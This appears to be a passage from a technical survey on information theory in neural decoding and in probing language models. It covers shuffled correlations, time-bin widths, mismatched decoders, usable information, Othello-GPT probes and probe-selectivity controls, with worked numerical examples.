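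Finding less information in Â than in A doesn't prove that such a map exists, because the map's existence is a stronger condition. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) discusses pairs of channels in which one carries at least as much information as the other for every distribution of inputs, yet no random processing of its output reproduces the other channel. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) explains Blackwell's theorem, which states that a map from A to Â exists exactly when a person with A can do at least as well as a person with Â in every decision about Y, whatever the rewards for right and wrong answers. This comparison assumes that each person uses the best rule for their own data, so it doesn't show how well a rule made for Â will work on A.

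### Shuffled responses

Latham and Nirenberg gave two examples in which shuffling changes the information by a quarter of a bit, in opposite directions, although a decoder that ignores correlations loses nothing in either. There are two equally likely stimuli and two neurons, each with response levels 1 to 3. Each stimulus produces two equally likely pairs of responses:

| Pairs for stimulus 1 | Pairs for stimulus 2 | Information in real data | Information in shuffled data |
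|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) or (2,1) | (2,3) or (3,2) | 1 bit | 0.75 bits |
| (1,1) or (2,2) | (2,2) or (3,3) | 0.5 bits | 0.75 bits |

In the first row, every real pair identifies the stimulus. Shuffling makes the neurons independent, so each stimulus now produces the pair (2,2) a quarter of the time, and this pair doesn't indicate which stimulus was shown. In the second row, the ambiguous pair (2,2) makes up half of the real responses. Shuffling reduces its share to a quarter, which raises the information.

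Each neuron on its own responds the same way in both rows, so the shuffled data are identical, and so is a decoder trained on them. This decoder extracts all the information in the real responses, which is 1 bit in the first row and half a bit in the second. In the first row, it extracts more than its training data contain because the ambiguous pair never occurs in the real data, and the decoder assigns the correct probabilities to every pair that does.

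Two units with Gaussian noise show the same effect. Suppose two labels are equally common, both activations are 1 higher on average for label 1 than for label 0, and the noise in each has a variance of 1. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, give a general formula for a linear decoder trained on one data set and run on another. It uses the first data set to set the weights and the second to determine the noise. Here the units are interchangeable, so a decoder trained on shuffled data simply adds the two activations and compares the sum with a threshold. If the real noise has correlation c, the formula for the distance between the labels in standard deviations becomes

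d = 2 / √(2 + 2c)

The 2 on top is the difference between the average sums for the two labels, and 2 + 2c is the variance of the sum.

In the shuffled data c is zero, so d is 1.41 and the decoder is right 76.0% of the time, which is the best any decoder can do on those data. If the correlation in the real data is −0.5, the noise in the two activations tends to cancel when the decoder adds them. The variance of the sum falls from 2 to 1, and the same decoder is right 84.1% of the time. The shuffled data contain about 0.29 bits about the label, but the decoder's probabilities give about 0.41 bits on the real data, and about 0.49 bits after tempering corrects their underconfidence.

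If the correlation is +0.5, both activations tend to be too high or too low at the same time. The variance of the sum rises to 3, and the decoder's accuracy on the real data falls to 71.8%. Equal weights are still the best ones, so no other decoder could score higher on the real data. The highest possible accuracy is lower on the real data than on the shuffled data.

When the correlation is −0.5, a random map can turn the real data into the shuffled data by adding noise to the sum of the activations and shrinking the variation in their difference, which carries no information about the label. When the correlation is +0.5, the map would have to remove noise from the sum without changing the distance between the labels, and no map can do this without using the label.

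Shuffling can also leave the amount of information unchanged while a decoder trained on the shuffled data loses some of it. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (2006), illustrate this by tilting the cloud of responses for each stimulus until the two effects separate. In the Gaussian example, it happens if the mean differences are 2 and 1 and the correlation is 0.8:

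| Mean difference | Correlation | Best decoder on shuffled data | Same decoder on real data | Best decoder on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| (1, 1) | +0.5 | 76.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| (2, 1) | +0.8 | 86.8% | 80.9% | 86.8% |

In the last row, a decoder has to take the correlation into account to reach 86.8% on the real data. Someone who compared only the best scores on real and shuffled data would wrongly conclude that the correlation made no difference.

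In recordings of pairs of neurons, according to Averbeck and colleagues, shuffling usually changed the information by less than 10%. The effect can be much larger in populations. In one model with correlations of at most 0.1, shuffling made a difference of under 1% for a pair, but a few thousand neurons appeared to carry almost 25 times as much information after shuffling as before. (The measure here was Fisher information, which concerns how precisely a decoder can estimate a stimulus and has no upper limit in bits.)

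*Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* reports that, in recordings from the part of a rat's brain that processes touch from the whiskers, shuffling the trials raised decoding performance by an average of 44% when the researchers pooled the neurons' responses. This fits the example with positive correlation, since the neurons' noise was positively correlated and pooling added it up. For the optimal linear decoder, which can weight neurons differently, shuffling sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Both comparisons used separate decoders for the original and shuffled data, so they measure how shuffling changes the responses, not how well a decoder trained on one works on the other.

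The information in shuffled data is also hard to estimate. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that shuffling a limited number of trials leaves some chance correlations. Small errors in a decoder's weights can also lower its score more after shuffling. When many neurons carry redundant information, a decoder can give too little weight to the best ones and still do well, but shuffling removes much of this redundancy. A trained decoder's score on shuffled data may therefore understate the information they contain.

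### Wider time bins

When spikes are counted in wider and wider time bins, the information they carry can fall and then rise again. Eyherabide and Samengo give an example in which 5-millisecond bins keep all the information about two stimuli, 10-millisecond bins keep none, and 15-millisecond bins keep all of it again. Researchers often widen the bins to test the importance of spike timing, expecting the information to fall as they do, with a sharp drop at the precision that matters.

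Their example uses patterns of two or three spikes, but a single spike is enough to show the effect. Suppose one stimulus always produces a spike 10 to 15 milliseconds after it appears, and the other always produces one after 15 to 20 milliseconds. With 10-millisecond bins, both spikes fall into the bin from 10 to 20, so the stimuli can't be told apart. With 15-millisecond bins, the boundary at 15 milliseconds puts the spikes in different bins.

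This doesn't violate the data processing inequality. A researcher can compute the counts for 10- or 15-millisecond bins by adding neighbouring 5-millisecond bins, so neither can carry more information than the 5-millisecond version. But nobody can compute the 15-millisecond counts from the 10-millisecond ones, because this would require splitting the bin from 10 to 20 milliseconds in half, so the inequality doesn't order those two descriptions, although one looks coarser. By the inequality, 20-millisecond bins would carry no more information than 10-millisecond bins if they started at the same time, because each wide bin would be the sum of two narrow ones.

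Eyherabide and Samengo found a similar reversal in published experimental data, using 5-, 10- and 15-millisecond bins over a 60-millisecond window, though they describe such cases as rare. So a steady decline with bin width is common, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The absence of a drop can also mislead. In another of their examples, one stimulus produces a spike at a random time in the first 10 milliseconds and the other produces one between 20 and 30 milliseconds, so bins of 5, 10 and 15 milliseconds all keep the full information. As Eyherabide notes, this proves that an observer can use any of the three widths, but it doesn't show how precisely the neuron times its spikes.

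### Frames and letters

Two uses of a decoder may lose the same number of bits but different information. Eyherabide's example has four equally likely pictures, each with a square or round frame around the letter A or B, so the frame and the letter each carry 1 bit. A neuron's first-spike time depends only on the frame, and its spike count depends only on the letter. In clean recordings, the first spike comes in time step 2 for one frame and time step 3 for the other, and the neuron produces two spikes for A and four for B. The clean responses therefore identify the picture and carry 2 bits.

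The noisy recordings shift the first-spike time and the spike count separately, each by −1, 0 or +1 steps with equal probability. The two frames then produce times 1 to 3 and times 2 to 4. Only times 1 and 4 identify the frame, and these occur in a third of trials, so a third of a bit about the frame remains. The two letters produce counts 1 to 3 and counts 3 to 5, which overlap only at 3, so two thirds of a bit about the letter remains. In total, the noisy recordings carry 1 bit, half of the original information.

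A decoder trained on the noisy recordings and run on the clean ones never gets the letter wrong, because the clean counts are always 2 or 4, and these identify the letter in the noisy data. It gets no information about the frame, because the clean first-spike times are always 2 or 3, and both frames produce these two times equally often in the noisy data. The decoder again extracts 1 bit out of 2, but this time all of it is about the letter.

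Adding noise to the clean recordings makes this decoder extract more. If the researcher randomly shifts the clean first-spike times in the same way as before, a third of them move to steps 1 or 4, where the decoder can tell the frames apart. The counts stay clean, so it still identifies every letter. The loss falls from 50% to about 33%:

| Data given to the decoder | Bits about the frame | Bits about the letter | Total lost |
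|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Clean recordings | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Clean recordings with noise added to the times | 0.33 | 1 | 33% |
| Clean recordings with noise added to the counts | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |

The noise reduces the information in the recordings from 2 bits to 1.33, but it moves some of the remaining information to times for which the decoder has a useful rule. Moving every spike from step 2 to step 1, and from step 3 to step 4, would work better, because the decoder would then identify every picture. A researcher needs some knowledge of how the clean recordings differ from the training data to choose the right change, because noise in the wrong place makes decoding worse, as the last row shows.

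### When the two uses agree

Eyherabide and Samengo varied the probabilities of the stimuli and responses in several hypothetical experiments to see how far matched and mismatched use can differ. They compared the information in Â with the information a tempered decoder trained on Â extracts from A. The table gives the smallest and largest differences they found, as a percentage of I(Y;A). A positive number means the decoder extracts more from A than Â contains.

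| How the description alters the responses | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the correlation between first-spike time and count | −34% | +59% |
| Moves each spike at random within a 15 ms window centred on it | −32% | +41% |
| Confuses neighbouring spike times | −16% | +98% |
| Shifts each spike by a quarter of a cycle | −100% | 0% |
| Shuffles spikes within fixed 15 ms bins | 0% | 0% |
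| Draws a new count at random for each first-spike time | 0% | 0% |

The extremes come from a numerical search and are not exact limits. Eyherabide's 2016 search had reached only +77% for the confusion of neighbouring times. Eyherabide and Samengo showed in *When and why noise correlations are important in neural decoding* (2013) that the decoder may also extract more than the tempered measure indicates.

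Earlier researchers had noticed such differences for correlations and attributed them to the lack of a stimulus-independent map from the real responses to the shuffled ones, or to shuffled responses that never occur in reality. The confusion of neighbouring times rules out both as a general explanation, because it is a random map that ignores the stimulus, and the same three spike times occur before and after it. The differences arise because the decoder's input has changed from Â to A.

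Eyherabide and Samengo prove that responses shuffled to remove correlations carry no information exactly when a decoder trained on them extracts none from the real responses, even after tempering. In the exclusive-or function, for example, each of the two units is on half the time for either label, so the shuffled responses carry no information about the label, and a decoder trained on them extracts none of the 1 bit in the original pair. For other kinds of description, a decoder still extracts nothing if the description carries no information, but it can also extract nothing when the description is informative. A decoder trained on the shifted phases extracted nothing from the original ones, although the shifted phases carried a full bit.

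The two rows of zeros in the table illustrate a more general theorem. Suppose the possible responses fall into fixed groups, and the random map replaces each response with one drawn from its own group. Suppose also that the probabilities of the draw depend only on the group, not on the original response. Then matched and mismatched use give the same result if every real response can also occur in the description.

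The proof is short. Once the map has been applied, the particular member of a group is a random draw, so it provides no evidence about the stimulus beyond the group itself. For any response â in group G,

p(y|â) = p(y|G)

A decoder trained on Â therefore assigns the same probabilities to every member of the group. Since A and Â always belong to the same group, the decoder gives the same answer for both. It loses the same information, has the same accuracy, and confuses the same properties of the stimulus with either input. In this case, the information in Â is an upper limit on what the decoder extracts from A.

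Shuffling spikes within fixed 15-millisecond bins meets the condition. Each spike stays in its bin, and its new position there doesn't depend on its old one. Moving each spike within a 15-millisecond window centred on its own position doesn't meet the condition, because the windows for nearby spikes overlap rather than forming separate groups, and the new position still contains some evidence about the old one. A simple check is to apply the map twice. Shuffling within fixed bins a second time leaves the distribution unchanged, while moving each spike a second time spreads the spikes further. A map that passes this check may still fail the theorem's other requirements.

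The condition is sufficient for equal loss but not necessary. In the frame-and-letter example, the clean times 2 and 3 have overlapping ranges in the noisy data, so the condition fails, yet the loss is 50% in both matched and mismatched use. An equal loss therefore doesn't show that the condition holds, or that the same information is missing in both cases.

A formula can also obscure the difference between the two uses. To measure the loss from a deterministic description Â = f(A), several earlier papers calculated ΔI with the decoder's probabilities for f(a), the altered response. Eyherabide points out that this measures matched use, because the decoder then receives the description. For the shifted phases, the calculation gives a loss of zero, since the shift is reversible. Measuring mismatched use requires putting the original response a into the decoder trained on shifted phases. In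 the four-phase example, the decoder's answers then contain no information about the label.

Eyherabide suggests that a decoder for a neural prosthesis, a device controlled by brain signals, could be trained on noisy recordings and then used on better ones without retraining. The constructed examples prove that this can work, but they assume the decoder's builder has the exact probabilities of the noisy responses. They don't show how often real recordings differ from the decoder's training data in a way that helps.

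## What a limited probe can use

Mutual information counts everything an ideal decoder could extract, however much computation that takes. Someone who fits a linear probe usually wants to know only how much a linear probe can learn about Y from A. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure for this called V-information, or usable information. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when a network processes its input.

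### Usable information

Let V be a stated family of probes, such as all linear probes. Usable information is the difference between two losses:

H_V(Y) = the lowest average loss that probes in V can reach without any activations

H_V(Y|A) = the lowest average loss that probes in V can reach when they receive A

I_V(A→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|A)

If V contains every possible rule, these are the ordinary entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information. Xu and colleagues require only that if some probe in V gives certain label probabilities for one input, V also contains a probe that gives the same probabilities for every input and when there is no input. Some probe in V can then always do as well with the activations as without them, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if A and Y are independent.

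Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with encrypted messages. Let A be a message encrypted with RSA, whose public key is known, let Y be the topic of the message, and let V be a family of ordinary text classifiers. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text from A, so the two carry the same mutual information with the topic. But a classifier in V can learn almost nothing about the topic from A, so I_V(A→Y) is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises the usable information because it performs a computation that no classifier in V can. The data processing inequality still holds, because it concerns mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged.

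In the exclusive-or example, likewise, linear probes can use none of the 1 bit until they also receive the product of the two units.

Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information if V can state the true label frequencies. Restricting the probes can only raise the loss, so H_V(Y|A) is at least H(Y|A). If V can state the label frequencies, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), and the difference between the two can't exceed I(Y;A). Linear probes meet this condition, because setting W to zero and choosing b gives any label frequencies. For a linear probe with a true loss of L,

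H(Y) − L ≤ I_V(A→Y) ≤ I(Y;A)

If no probe in V can output the label frequencies, the measured usable information may be too high. Suppose every probe in V has to assign 90% to one of two labels. If the labels are balanced, the lowest loss without activations is 1.74 bits. If A is a copy of the label with 10% errors, the loss with activations is 0.47 bits. Usable information is then 1.27 bits, although A carries only 0.53 bits about the label and the label's entropy is 1 bit. Subtracting the loss with activations from H(Y) instead of H_V(Y) avoids this.

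Xu and colleagues also proved that usable information can be estimated from samples if V is not too flexible. Their estimate uses the lowest losses that probes in V can reach on the sample. With high probability, its error is at most the sum of two terms. One measures how well V can fit random noise in a sample of that size, and the other depends on how extreme the probes' log probabilities can be. Both terms usually shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. The guarantee is loose. For a family of linear regressions with limited weights, and inputs and targets of length at most 1, the bound at 95% confidence is about half a bit with 10,000 examples and 0.05 bits with a million.

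This gives an upper bound on usable information, which is impossible for mutual information without further assumptions. We can't tell from a sample whether the labels are random or follow an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each activation vector separately. But a small family of probes can use almost no information in either case, so we can estimate its usable information without knowing which case holds. This doesn't work for a more flexible family. With 5,120 activations and 288 examples, unrestricted linear probes can fit any labels, so the estimate from the sample would be the full entropy of the labels, regardless of how much information the probes can actually use.

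### When processing cannot help

A restricted version of the data processing inequality survives. Let t be a map that someone applies to the activations before probing. Suppose that for every probe f in V, the combined rule "apply t, then f" is also in V. Any loss that a probe reaches on t(A) can then be reached by a probe in V on A itself, so

H_V(Y|A) ≤ H_V(Y|t(A))

The loss without activations doesn't depend on t, and subtracting gives

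I_V(t(A)→Y) ≤ I_V(A→Y)

Linear maps before unrestricted linear probes meet the condition. If t multiplies the activations by a matrix M and adds a vector c, a linear probe on the result computes

W(MA + c) + b = (WM)A + (Wc + b)

which is another linear probe on A. Rotating the activations, discarding some of them or projecting them onto fewer dimensions therefore can't help a linear probe, apart from making it easier to fit. If t is reversible, the inequality holds in both directions and the usable information stays the same.

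For example, the time-series model PatchTST cuts a series into patches of 16 values and first applies a linear projection to each patch. In the experiments of *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), this projection was full-rank, so it lost no information, and linear probes could use exactly as much after it as before. For labels computed from properties such as a patch's variance, linear probes on the projected patches scored about 30% to 42%, against 25% for guessing. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 to 34.5 percentage points after the model's nonlinear feed-forward layer. Probes with a hidden layer had already reached their highest accuracy on the projected patches. Those patches contained the information, and these probes could in effect recover the raw values and calculate the labels themselves.

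As this case shows, the restricted inequality doesn't cover nonlinear maps before linear probes. It can also fail for linear maps if the probes have a limit or penalty on the size of their weights. Suppose a single unit is 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, the labels are balanced, and a logistic probe's weight can't exceed 1. The probe can assign the correct label a probability of at most 52.5%, so only 0.07 bits are usable. Multiplying the unit by 100 lets the same family use almost the full bit. Achieving this without the scaling would take a weight of 100 on the original unit, which V doesn't allow.

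If only W is limited, the inequality still holds for rotations and any other linear map that never lengthens a vector. But activations in different layers often differ in scale. If a researcher applies the same penalty at every layer, a rise in probe accuracy may mean only that the activations have grown. Scaling each layer's activations to the same variance before fitting removes the effect of overall size.

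### The Othello board

A case from 2022 and 2023 shows how much a linear probe's result can depend on the choice of labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The model's input contained only the names of the squares where players moved, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

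Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes on the trained network were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares on the trained network, but did little better than linear probes on an untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the trained network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

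Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same model with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labelling it black or white. Linear probes then did slightly better than nonlinear probes had done on the colours. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

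| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

The colour of an Othello disc is the exclusive-or of whether the disc belongs to the player to move and whether that player is black. A linear probe can read whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", but it can't flip that answer on every other turn to get the colour. If Li and colleagues had used only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and a linear probe would have found the colours too.

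The low linear scores showed only that linear probes could not use the information to predict one set of labels. They did not show that the information was missing, since the moves determine the whole board. The nonlinear probes could predict the same labels because they could combine the two facts.

### Linear and nonlinear probes on recent models

A nonlinear probe with enough hidden units can reproduce any linear probe, so the larger family has at least as much usable information. In practice, the nonlinear probe often scores lower because it is harder to fit. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used both kinds to predict whether a language model would solve a problem, from its activations before it began to answer. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance:

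| Model and task | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high effort | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, coding, high effort | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics, single answer | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, coding | 0.91 | 0.56 |

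Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the third row as a sign that longer reasoning leaves the information in place but makes it harder to read linearly. They may be right, but the model solved 92% of those problems, so the probes had few failures to learn from. When the researchers predicted the model's average success rate on another set of problems, the rank correlation at high effort was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe can't have had less usable information, so its lower score must come from fitting.

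Other recent comparisons found that adding a hidden layer to a probe made little difference. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for the truthfulness of medical statements on four language models, and a hidden layer raised the average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.763. In *MedProb* (2026), on questions about medical images, a hidden layer lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and raised it from 81.4% to 81.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

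The gap between linear and nonlinear probes can be larger in early layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small models on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. Nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers where the answer became readable, but by about 6 in one early layer. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found a similar pattern for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that links images and text. In the early layers, a nonlinear probe extracted more than a linear one, about as much as it could extract from an unordered list of the words. By layer 10 its advantage had disappeared. The paper concludes that the relation is lost from the activations at the last token. The CLIP results make a simple nonlinear code less likely, but they can't show that the mutual information has fallen, since a stronger probe might still recover the relation.

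*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures information that is present but not in a form the model's output layer can read. Its measure, the probe gap, is the difference in accuracy between a nonlinear and a linear readout. A large gap shows that the information is there, but the nonlinear readout may perform a calculation that the model never does, as the probes on PatchTST could.

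### How strong a probe should be

The possibility that a probe does the work itself led to a dispute about the size of probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high score shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. To tell these apart, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang subtracted its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real tags and called the difference selectivity. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model:

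| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags but more than 20 on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore favoured linear probes and small hidden layers. They also found that dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps the first layer makes individual words easier to recognize, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

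Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between activations encoding the tags and a probe learning them as a "false dichotomy". A probe can learn to predict the tags from the activations only if the activations carry information about them. They therefore saw no reason to prefer a simple probe to a better-performing one.

They are right about mutual information, and this applies to the random tags too. If the activations identify the word, they also determine its random tag, so a probe that predicts the tag correctly has extracted real information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a prompt-based probe. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that gap, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption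 that representations can't encode random labels.

But Hewitt and Liang's control is still useful for testing a different claim, that a network has grouped nouns together and verbs together. A probe that can memorize tens of thousands of words would score well without this grouping, so its accuracy is weak evidence. The accuracy of a linear probe with high selectivity is better evidence, though linear probes also memorized most of the random tags.

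Zhu and Rudzicz tried to reconcile the two approaches. Pimentel and colleagues' control replaced the activations with fixed word vectors, rather than changing the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that if both methods measure loss, each estimates the information with an error equal, apart from a constant, to the difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which nobody can calculate without the true probabilities. Their derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, but a tag that depends on the word is not. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and reported high agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. Rankings by accuracy and by loss agreed about as poorly when both used the same control.

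A control is easier to interpret when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their success.

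### Measuring how easy extraction is

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard the labels are to extract instead of limiting the probe. Suppose Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe shortens the message, since a label to which it gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, but Bob needs the probe too. In the variational code, Alice also sends a description of its weights. In the online code, she sends a small block of labels without a probe, both fit the same probe to that block, and she uses it to encode the next, larger block. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels, so the message is short if the probe learns from few examples. On ELMo's first layer, a large nonlinear probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on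 Hewitt and Liang's random ones, but the online code needed about 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.56 per random tag. The average code length per label can't be less than H(Y|A), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives another lower bound on mutual information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this kind of probe.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, objected that description length grows without limit as the data set grows. They proposed Bayesian mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce the loss of a learner with given prior beliefs and a given amount of data. It can be negative. Suppose a balanced label and an on/off unit are independent, but the learner initially believes they agree two times in three. Seeing the unit then raises the learner's loss from 1 bit to 1.085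 bits. Bayesian mutual information can't exceed the true value if the learner's estimate of the label frequencies is at least as close to the truth as the average of its predictions from the activations. Under technical conditions, it approaches the true mutual information as the data grows if the learner's hypotheses include the true distribution, and usable information if they don't. Pimentel and Cotterell plotted it for training sets from one example to a whole corpus. For grammatical relations in English, BERT and similar models gave negative values when there was little data, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors. Values for fastText's shorter vectors stayed positive. For parts of speech, the values for random word vectors slowly approached those for fastText, as expected, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so carry the same information.

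In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured what a network's activations add to a baseline, such as the word itself. Suppose the activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. A probe on the activations would do worse than a probe on the word, because most words are unambiguous, and the usual comparison of the two would suggest that the network had contributed nothing. Hewitt and colleagues trained one probe on the baseline B and the activations A together, and another on B with zeros in place of A. The difference in loss estimates I_V(A→Y|B), the usable information about the property Y that A adds to B. In ELMo, the usual comparison estimated that the first layer added 0.20 bits about part of speech and the second 0.16, while conditional probing estimated 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline came from information already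 available from the word. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, information about part of speech also seemed to fade in later layers, but the information not available from the word lasted much longer.

### What the network itself can read

Researchers often defend linear probes by arguing that a network's own parts read activations linearly. In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions by multiplying activations by fixed matrices, and the final step computes token scores in the same way. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that if such a step reads a property, the relevant part of the activations must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. The proof is that a linear readout computes a weighted sum of the activations, so changes at right angles to the weights have no effect on it.

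The theorem applies only to properties that a linear step can read, because Saurez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a communicable feature. A transformer can also use information that no linear probe can read, because its feed-forward layers and its calculation of attention weights are nonlinear. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network must store every property it uses in linear form.

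Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the activations that fed the output layer reached only about 20%. The output layer could therefore use far more of the information in those activations than the probe could. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well. They conclude that a nonlinear output layer allows linear structure but doesn't require it.

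A linear probe can also read information that a network doesn't report. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the probe could identify the altered sentence long before the model could name it. Before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. A further test used three untrained networks and left out the question about the altered sentence. With a strong injection, a probe identified the sentence in 31.5% of cases immediately after the list and in 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without the injection. The random weights had carried information forward that the probe could read, although the networks hadn't been trained to use it.

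The model's own answer is an equally poor guide to what it can read in general. The finished model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when Rubin and colleagues made the injection at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time when they made an equally strong one at layer 6. They also note that even when the probe and the model are both right, the model may rely on different features.

In *Decoding the Brain* (2017), the philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein make a similar argument about brain scans. They criticize the "decoder's dictum", the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Neuroscientists often defend the principle on the grounds that a neuron could plausibly do what a linear classifier does. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any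 difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, one study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from scans of the primary visual cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from area V5, which specializes in motion.

They also argue that a failure to decode is weak evidence of absence. Researchers could not decode face identity from scans of certain areas of the macaque brain, although recordings from single neurons showed that those areas represent it strongly. Even decoding that predicts behaviour doesn't show that the brain uses the decoded information, because a region may carry unused information that correlates with what the brain does use. Some of these problems arise because brain scans are coarse, which doesn't affect language models. But a classifier with access to every activation has even more differences to exploit.

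To test whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers can change the activations and observe the output. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the nonlinear probe read a different colour on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector from their linear probe at each layer. Measured against the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors when the activations were unchanged, 0.12 with Li's method and 0.10 with Nanda's. This drop in errors is good evidence that the model uses the board to choose its moves.

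The same test gave a different result for a smaller model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of larger models, but the interventions gave no evidence that the model used this information. A four-layer version with one attention head per layer did use it.

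A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because the researcher may have changed the wrong direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of finding directions that distinguish three kinds of error in a language model's medical answers. The directions from a trained probe were very different from those computed from average differences in activations, yet the two sets classified the errors with almost the same accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%). A probe's accuracy therefore can't show which set of directions, if either, the network uses.

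## Coarse descriptions of activations and the conclusions drawn from them

Researchers often replace a layer's thousands of activations with a description that is easier to understand, such as a short list of named features, and judge the network by how well a probe can predict a property from that description. If the description is computed only from the activations, a high score gives a lower bound on the information they carry about the property. A low score is harder to interpret, because the description may have dropped the information or kept it in a form that the probe decodes poorly.

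### What goes into each description

| Description | How researchers obtain it | Computed from A alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Weighted sums of the activations, along the directions in which they vary most | Yes |
| On/off codes | A threshold for each activation or feature | Yes |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Weighted sums of the activations, with all but a few set to zero | Yes |
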